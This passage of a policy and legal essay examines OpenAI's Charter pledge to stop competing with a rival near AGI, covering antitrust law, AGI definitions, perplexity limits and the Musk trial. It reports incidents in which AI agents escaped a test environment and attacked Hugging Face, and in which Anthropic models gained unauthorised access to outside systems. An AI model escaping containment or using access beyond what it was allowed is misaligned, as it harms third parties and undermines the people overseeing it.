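OpenAI could also use one of Altman's own warnings to argue against the clause. He warns against a future in which "a small handful of companies" hold power by controlling superintelligence, and that handful would shrink if one of the few leading labs dropped out. The Charter contains the same tension, since it also promises that OpenAI will avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". The clause makes sense only if a careful monopoly is, at least for a while, less dangerous than a race.

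In the same post Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He did not say whether these five principles replace the Charter, add to it, or restate it for a wider audience. If they replace it, he broke that promise in the post itself by not saying so. Formally, the Charter's principles still apply, because the PBC told California in the memorandum that it would use them. In daily work, staff and directors may well follow the newer document, which their chief executive wrote.

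### Applying the clause to Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the obvious test case for whether the clause would oblige OpenAI to stop competing with another company in late 2026. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) counts it among OpenAI's top competitors.

On values, a supporter of Anthropic could point out that the company is also a public benefit corporation and says it wants advanced AI to benefit humanity in the long term. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has investors who expect a return, and that almost any AI company would claim the same aim. The two companies' dealings with the Pentagon make agreement harder. Not For Private Gain cites a Fortune report that OpenAI struck a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, hours after President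 Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts. People who disagree about how far an AI company should serve the military will draw opposite conclusions about which company has the right values. More facts would not settle the question of values, because the disagreement is about the standard.

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

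Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Not For Private Gain judged a similar incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, to be arguably more serious. The paper attributed Anthropic's incident to an outside vendor's misconfiguration, whereas OpenAI's models had found and exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's own containment. This comparison helps Anthropic if "safety-conscious" means more careful than OpenAI, but much less if it means an absolute standard that both companies might fail to meet. The term also describes an attitude, so Anthropic's supporters could count its disclosure in its favour, while its critics could say that a safety-conscious lab would have checked the test environment first.

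For the test of closeness, by contrast, the missing facts exist but outsiders can't get them. A capability ranking can show which company's released models do better on a set of tasks, but not how far either company is from AGI or what either has running internally. Neither a clear lead for Anthropic nor a tie would therefore establish whether Anthropic was close to AGI.

The companies' own forecasts don't help much. Altman expects OpenAI to have AGI by the end of 2026. Amodei wrote in 2024 that what he calls "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Both men run companies that benefit when investors believe AGI is near. Taken at face value, both forecasts put AGI well within the Charter's two years. Anthropic would then qualify as close on the wide reading of "before we do", but not on the narrow reading, because OpenAI would be just as close.

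Nobody can check a better-than-even chance for a single event either. If a forecaster gave Anthropic a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and it didn't, the forecast could still have been reasonable. To apply the trigger, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to agree in advance on a forecaster or a measurable substitute, such as a set of tasks that a system must complete. Without one, OpenAI could put the chance at 45% based on the same evidence everyone else has, and keep competing without breaking any promise.

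### The antitrust obstacle

Even if OpenAI decided that a rival had met every condition of its promise, keeping the promise might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors that one will stop competing is close to a textbook example.

The law applies to agreements, so OpenAI could stop competing on its own. It could shut down its largest training runs and publish its safety research for anyone to use. The legal risk comes from the "case-by-case agreements", in which OpenAI would settle terms with the project it was giving way to. But without an agreement, OpenAI would have no assurance that the rival would use the extra time for safety, which is the reason for stopping.

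A lawsuit over a much looser form of cooperation shows how quickly the risk can become real. These events took a week in September 2026:

- 12 September: Amodei published his essay. He wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver.
- 14 September: Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation.
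- 15 September: Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.
- 18 September: Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, in a proposed class action called *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*.

The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They argue that this reduces what customers get from a paid AI subscription, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They use Amodei's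 remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

This case may be weak. An essay followed by sympathetic replies is not obviously an agreement, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. A stop-and-assist deal would be much easier to challenge in court. The plaintiffs would have a signed contract in which one competitor agreed to quit, and customers would lose a whole competitor instead of getting new models somewhat later.

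Good motives might not make the clause lawful. Stan notes that the *Buist* plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is very nearly OpenAI's reason for the clause.

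Some lawyers think the companies have more room than this suggests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes allow collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law can recognise genuine safety cooperation or whether slowing the release of new capabilities needs special protection. The answer probably differs for the two halves of the clause. OpenAI could share methods for testing or containing models with little legal risk, but the promise to stop competing would need protection, as would the limits on AI capability that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026.

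The companies have asked for that protection, and the response so far has been hostile. They asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration called the idea "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is that the largest companies want to use safety to protect themselves from smaller competitors. It has some basis, since a pact among the leading companies would preserve their lead. It applies less well to the stop-and-assist clause, because the company invoking the clause would give up its own position.

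Informal approval from a regulator would give only partial protection, because consumers can bring their own antitrust suits, as the four plaintiffs did. Full protection would probably take an act of Congress. California's attorney general enforces both the memorandum and the state's antitrust law, so if he pressed OpenAI to honour the clause, he would be asking it to make a kind of agreement that his office normally investigates.

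Antitrust law therefore gives OpenAI a respectable reason not to act, whether or not it wants to. Altman weakened that excuse when he said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption before working with its rivals on safety. If OpenAI will accept some legal risk to cooperate in general, it would have to explain why it would not do so for the one form of cooperation it has promised since 2018.

### The testing deal that fell through

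OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried to agree on a contract for a much smaller form of assistance. In September 2026, as OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two had come close to an agreement before that year's security incidents. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report, says the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding deal to test each other's models for flaws and dangers. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

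The deal reached the contract stage, but the companies then dropped it "for unknown reasons", according to a news summary quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests some possible reasons. A tester learns where a rival's model fails, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. If a company released a model despite a competitor's written warning and the model caused harm, the warning would also be damaging evidence. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that the liability in such a case "would be enormous".

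The worry about liability is plausible. The other explanations fit the reported terms less well. Any paying customer can already send questions to a commercial model, and the promise not to keep data would have dealt with distillation, at least on paper. Neither company has given its reasons, so the failure is only modest evidence about how they would behave under the stop-and-assist clause. Lehane's account of several weeks of joint work suggests that they had not lost interest in cooperating.

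Still, this deal would not have required either company to stop anything, give anything away or admit that the other was ahead, yet their lawyers did not finish it. It also would not have helped OpenAI decide whether to invoke the clause, because the draft left out unreleased models, which are the most likely to reveal that a rival is close to AGI.

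## How gradual progress affects a promise tied to AGI

Even if Anthropic let OpenAI inspect its unreleased models, OpenAI might not be able to tell whether Anthropic was close to AGI. OpenAI wrote the Charter as if AGI were a milestone that one project would reach before the others, but since 2025 the company's leaders have mostly described AI as improving step by step.

They have made three claims that are easy to confuse: that AGI arrives gradually, that the term is poorly defined, and that AGI is already here. All three could be true, but each weakens a pledge tied to AGI in a different way.

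### No sharp moment

In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it had once pictured AGI as a single moment of transformation but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Altman expressed the same view in OpenAI's April 2026 principles, writing that society has to deal with "each successive level of AI capability". He wrote that OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, was misplaced but led the company to release models in steps and learn from each one.

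If progress toward AGI is gradual, OpenAI's directors may never reach a day when they have to decide that a rival is close to it. Each model would be only a little better than the last, so the directors could always say that little had changed since the month before, when nobody thought they had to stop competing. After five years of this, the duty would still not have begun, even though the systems would be very different from those at the start. Gradual progress also makes it harder to tell who is ahead. One lab might lead in programming and another in biology, and the Charter has no rule for weighing one against the other.

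Mowshowitz disputed the gradual view in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that AI had already gone through several discontinuous changes and would go through more. OpenAI's own data partly support him. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's models barely improved at predicting text in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. But their other abilities grew throughout those three years because of later stages of training, so whether progress looks smooth depends on what one measures.

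### A definition OpenAI can choose

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI a weakly defined term, six months before he dismissed it as not very useful. In a footnote, he separated his everyday use of the word from its contractual meaning, writing that he used it to communicate clearly and did not mean to alter or interpret the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

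Nadella was blunter, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month that a company claiming an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and that the real test was the world economy growing at 10% a year. It normally grows at about 3%, so his test could put AGI many years after the date OpenAI might choose. The test also suited Microsoft, which at the time stood to lose access to OpenAI's new technology when AGI arrived.

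If OpenAI can choose how to define AGI, it can choose when its duty under the stop-and-assist clause begins. It could use a loose definition with investors, who like to hear that AGI is near, and a strict one with an attorney general who asks about the clause. The Charter's written definition limits this somewhat, but Altman doesn't have to use it when he tells the public how close AGI is.

### AGI as something already past

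In June 2025 Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", in an essay quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*. That December he told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that AGI had gone "whooshing by" without changing the world much. By September 2026 he was describing models as "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). The December remark is hard to reconcile with his forecast that OpenAI will have AGI internally by the end of 2026, unless he meant different things by "AGI".

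Altman may have good reasons for playing down AGI, although it is still part of OpenAI's mission. In April 2026 he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology so that nobody holds the ring. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, read this as a clue to why OpenAI now emphasises AGI less.

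If OpenAI has already built AGI, the stop-and-assist clause has probably expired without anyone using it, because no rival can now come close to AGI "before we do". In a private contract, the other party's silence could also look like waiver (voluntarily giving up a known right). Suppose a company promises to pay a partner when AGI arrives, says publicly that it has arrived, and doesn't pay. If the partner carries on for two years without complaint, a court might conclude that the partner had given up its right to the payment.

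Waiver is less of a threat to the Charter. Courts are reluctant to find that officials have lost the public's rights by doing nothing, and California's attorney general reserved all his rights in the memorandum. An attorney general would still find it awkward to invoke the clause years after OpenAI's chief executive had said the moment was over and nobody had objected.

### Testing the Charter's definition on OpenAI's agents

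OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, allows a rough test of the definition in one line of work. It measures how often AI agents complete research tasks that the company's staff give them. In October, the agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

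The Charter requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and each part of this raises a problem.

The agents only partly fit the description "highly autonomous". They worked unaided once they had a task, but people chose the tasks. OpenAI said in its first *Research acceleration* post, from September 2026, that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

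The success rate alone doesn't show whether agents "outperform humans." People also fail at research tasks, so an agent could beat them without succeeding 100% of the time, but OpenAI would need to know how often people fail. An agent can be worth using long before it outperforms anyone. If a researcher hands over three-hour tasks and redoes every failure, a 46% success rate saves an average of 1.38 hours per task, minus the time spent checking. The agents' economic effects, and some of their risks, therefore come well before AGI as the Charter defines it.

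"Most" depends on how one weights different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex inference coding, which is work on the software that runs finished models for users. If a job consisted of only these two tasks, the agents' average success rate would pass 50% once monitoring made up more than 46% of the job. Weighting by hours could easily give a different answer from weighting by wages.

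The choice of pass mark matters even more. The table extends the March-to-October trend, assuming the odds of success (successes per failure) keep growing at the same exponential rate. For the shorter tasks, those odds nearly tripled in seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85. The table's dates only illustrate the effect of the pass mark, because success on these tasks would not amount to AGI.

| Success rate required | Two-to-four-hour tasks | Four-to-eight-hour tasks |
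|---|---|---|
| 50% | November 2026 | Early 2027 |
| 90% | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |
| 99% | Mid-2029 | Early 2029 |

For the shorter tasks, people who agreed on all the data could still disagree by two and a half years about when the agents had passed. In general, the length of the disputed period equals the gap between the loosest and strictest reasonable readings divided by the speed of progress. If the odds improved twice as fast, the period would shrink to about 15 months, and a sudden enough jump would eliminate it. A vague definition is therefore most harmful when progress is gradual.

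The extrapolation is fragile. Under it, the longer tasks reach 99% before the shorter ones, which is implausible. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed during the year, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

All of this concerns one occupation at one company, in a field where AI is unusually strong. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects this length to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The Charter's definition of AGI doesn't exclude nursing or construction. If "most" means most of the wage bill, including manual work, AI may not meet the definition until robots are much better, however good the research agents become.

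So the agents of October 2026 did not meet the Charter's definition of AGI, even in AI research. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount, a large share but not most of it, for three months of access to frontier agents. If Altman is right that OpenAI will have AGI by the end of the year, either its internal models are far ahead of the agents in these figures or he is using a looser definition than the Charter's.

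The stop-and-assist clause would also require a comparison with a rival, which can't be made from the available numbers. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. As The Rundown AI explains, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by human working time. Comparing that 26% with the 46% on OpenAI's measure doesn't show which company is closer to AGI.

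### How a gradual trigger could still bind

A trigger based on probability has the advantage that directors can apply it without waiting for a clear moment when AGI arrives. The Charter's example is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which directors can estimate today. But they still need a definition of success. Even with a perfect forecast, a two-year trigger would move every date in the table two years earlier and leave the gaps between the dates for different pass marks unchanged. Directors could handle that by giving each definition a weight. If they thought success within two years was 90% likely on a loose definition, 55% on a middle one and 20% on a strict one, equal weights would give 55%, just enough for the clause to apply.

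Courts are also used to vague terms. They regularly decide whether someone took "reasonable care" or acted in "good faith" by looking at the purpose of the rule and at expert evidence. They need only decide which side of the boundary a particular case is on. A system that did nearly all paid work better than people would be AGI on any sensible reading, even if there were doubts about its predecessors. But a court might not rule until after the race the clause was meant to prevent.

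A plaintiff suing OpenAI could quote its leaders' own words, such as Altman's claim that AGI had gone by, because American courts generally admit a party's statements as evidence against it. OpenAI would answer that this was casual talk, and the vagueness of the term "AGI" would help its defense.

Even if progress toward AGI is gradual, a duty can start on a definite date, the day an expert panel rules that AGI has been reached. Partly for this reason, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 to have experts verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Nobody has set up a panel for the Charter, and OpenAI is not required to.

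The best way to handle gradual progress is probably to make the duties gradual too. The stop-and-assist clause requires nothing of OpenAI until a rival is close to AGI, and then it requires almost everything. Directors who invoke it too early may destroy the company for no reason, so they will want more certainty than they can get. A mistake would do less damage if the steps were smaller. OpenAI could, for example, promise to share its safety research when a rival's chance of success reached 10%, give the rival computing power for safety tests at 25%, and stop competing at 50%. Altman's principles describe successive levels of capability, so they fit this design better than the Charter's single trigger does, but they attach no duties to those levels.

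### Limits based on perplexity

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he suggested a way to set such bars, arguing that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

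A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its loss L and perplexity are:

- L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)
- Perplexity = e^L

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities", though he doesn't know what they will be, at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. That is almost exactly the same level if he uses natural logarithms.

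He proposed shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made this part of a broader plan. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they supported limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

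This avoids several weaknesses of the stop-and-assist clause. Nobody has to declare AGI, judge a rival's values or decide who is winning, and the limit would restrain the leader as well as its competitors. But someone still has to use judgment to choose the number, and nobody knows how perplexity corresponds to the work in the Charter's definition. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

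### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes these drawbacks in detail.

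The most serious objection is that loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks and a training program rewards success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The differences are large and come from OpenAI's own models, so this objection is hard to answer for any limit based on perplexity alone.

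Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a lab that trains a very capable model never to use the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text badly but could still do most other things.

His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI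 Speed Limit*.

Comparing companies would be difficult too. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If one model scores 0.7 on a passage of 100 tokens, an equally good model that splits the passage into 130 would score 0.54 and appear far past a limit of 0.68. Developers could largely fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

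Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare across labs and miss advances outside pretraining, and he proposed using "other measurements" as well. Kaplan's alternative is to add three measures: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover far more of what matters, but they would also bring back part of the problem with AGI, because a company near a limit could argue about which of the four measures should count.

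Larsen and colleagues judged that a simple perplexity limit would be good, though worse than other ways of slowing down, and that it could be part of a better system. That seems about right, but the limit is only a proposal for now and doesn't bind OpenAI or anyone else. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. They wrote that every leading lab should be willing to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that gives up human control, but a lab could make that commitment without accepting any particular limit on perplexity.

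## Who can enforce the pledges, and what has happened so far

No lab has adopted the perplexity limits, so nobody could sue over them. OpenAI has other duties that a court could enforce, but only for a plaintiff with standing, the legal right to bring that particular case. An ordinary member of the public has standing to enforce almost none of these duties, even though OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

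### Who may sue over each duty

| Duty | Who may sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's duty to its charitable purpose | The attorneys general, the nonprofit's own directors and, in limited cases, a donor | Directors rarely sue their colleagues |
| The California memorandum | The attorney general or the nonprofit | The PBC is not a party |
| The PBC directors' duty to balance profit against the mission | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Courts give directors a lot of discretion |
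| The nonprofit's Class N rights and its contract on the safety committee | The nonprofit | Nearly the same people run both organisations |
| Public statements such as the Charter | The attorneys general, and customers who lost money, if a statement was misleading | Breaking a public promise is not in itself illegal |

Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue over a PBC's balancing duty only if together they hold at least 2% of its shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, 2% is worth $25 billion. The nonprofit, Microsoft and a few other large investors hold enough, but only the nonprofit has an obvious reason to complain that OpenAI puts too much weight on profit.

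A stock market listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue. Shareholders of a listed PBC can bring a case if they together hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a few of them could pool enough stock. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects a director's decision if it was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would have approved it. The directors also owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help.

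A director of a charity can usually sue colleagues who are diverting it from its purpose. In 1964, California's Supreme Court let a few trustees of an osteopathic college sue over the majority's plan to turn it into a conventional medical school. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a court might apply Delaware's rules instead. But in principle one dissenting director could sue OpenAI for abandoning the mission, so it matters who sits on the nonprofit's board.

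Donors normally give up control of their gifts, but they can sue if they attached conditions or if the gift created a charitable trust. A charitable trust is property that someone must use for a stated charitable purpose.

Everyone else can only ask an attorney general to act. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, a coalition asked California's attorney general to sue OpenAI and ensure that its charitable assets went to independent nonprofits. He negotiated the memorandum instead. According to the Economic Security Project, another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, asked him in 2026 to get an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any stock market listing and to review whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments.

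The attorney general can also refuse to support someone else's lawsuit. Musk asked California to join his case against OpenAI, and the state declined in April 2025. In its letter, the state questioned how the case served the public and said that Musk appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

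### The request to declare GPT-4 an AGI

Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years and left its board in February 2018. He first sued on 29 February 2024, in state court in San Francisco, arguing that the founders had agreed to develop AGI through a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. Among other things, he asked the court to rule that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence, a decision OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit's board.

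Musk's request was weak. GPT-4 did not meet the Charter's definition of AGI because it did not outperform people at most economically valuable work, although Musk cited Microsoft's own researchers, who in 2023 had described it as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Musk was also not a party to the licence whose limits he wanted the court to apply.

Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so no judge ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

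### The federal case and the verdict

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win. But she offered him an early trial on his central claims. The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI that October did not end the case. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the officials could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

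The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. His lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos. Musk wanted the for-profit structure undone and $150 billion in damages paid to charity, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

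OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he could not control the company, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its lawyers also argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust.

The judge kept AI safety largely out of the trial. She repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on it and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). She said this trial was not about AI harming humanity, though a federal court might one day hold one that is.

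The outcome depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years, so his claims were too late if he had known, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said this deal had removed the profit caps, but it let them grow, and OpenAI did not remove them until 2025.

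The judge had twice refused to dismiss Musk's case as filed too late, because the timing was a disputed question of fact for a jury. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first item on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk's damages expert, who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, was still testifying when the verdict came. The finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims immediately.

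### What the court never decided

No judge or jury decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had broken one. The jurors also did not decide on Microsoft's role, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk himself had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the result a "substantive" decision, while Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Savitt is right that the jury decided a factual dispute, but the dispute was about what Musk knew and when. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI kept its promises, and critics of the exchange that replaced the profit cap can make the same arguments as before.

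Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested the appeal would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and she thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this finding. Even if Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had broken a trust.

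The verdict does not bind the attorneys general. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over misused charitable assets, so he could sue over the 2019 transfer until about 2029 and over the restructuring until 2035. His conditional agreement not to object to the restructuring is a bigger obstacle.

### The safety committee's first year

The best evidence so far that the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Kolter. He testified that, besides the two delays the committee had formally requested, its questions or requests for data had ended up delaying a model "many other times". He also said nobody had pushed back.

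He was under oath, and two formal delays are more than many critics had expected. But Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, when or why. OpenAI's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to make a major sacrifice.

The committee faced a harder test in July 2026. Hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face raised the alarm.

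OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to stop the tests. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. These look like decisions where only the mission is supposed to count. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs in time.

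Even if it had, its clearest power is to halt a release, and OpenAI was testing these models internally. The attack therefore exposed the gap in the state conditions for models OpenAI uses only internally.

OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, but the committee may not have the resources to do so properly. Its members are part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people for grantmaking. The nonprofit also still had no chief executive.

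### Christiano's appointment and the annual report

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit met the requirement for a second director who does not sit on the PBC's board. It chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment team and later worked at the US government's AI safety institute.

OpenAI Report Card, a site that critics of the restructuring published in October, called this the bare minimum and said it looked like public relations because it came during an uproar over the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but Not For Private Gain had asked for a director with expertise in safety oversight, and Christiano plainly has it.

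The nonprofit added him as an eleventh director but removed no one from the PBC's board, so nine people still sit on both boards. He and Kolter would need four of those nine to win a vote on the nonprofit's board. They could still put objections on record, and either might have standing to sue if the majority abandoned the mission.

The PBC also has to publish its first annual report on progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain expected the report soon after 28 October 2026, the first anniversary of the restructuring, and asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, including how it had told the committee about safety incidents and how many staff the committee had. It is unclear whether OpenAI had published the report by early December. The report could meet the requirement without mentioning the Charter or the stop-and-assist clause.

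### What the critics' grades are worth

On nonprofit control, OpenAI Report Card concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" but not the intent of the memorandum. That seems fair. Its harsher verdict on safety rests partly on the claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring, but the word was already missing from the legal mission. A more serious criticism is that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams, although according to the site this happened over roughly two years, so some of the teams were probably gone before the restructuring.

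The site also raises a concern about conflicts of interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold personal stakes. Charity law and the PBC's own conflict rules are meant for cases like this, though such deals can be fair to OpenAI. Enforcing either starts with the directors, who may have to judge their colleagues.

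OpenAI has responded to the broader criticism by calling for tougher industry-wide rules. After the Hugging Face attack, it urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law, with shutdown controls and independent audits. OpenAI Report Card objects that the company's own reforms are still voluntary.

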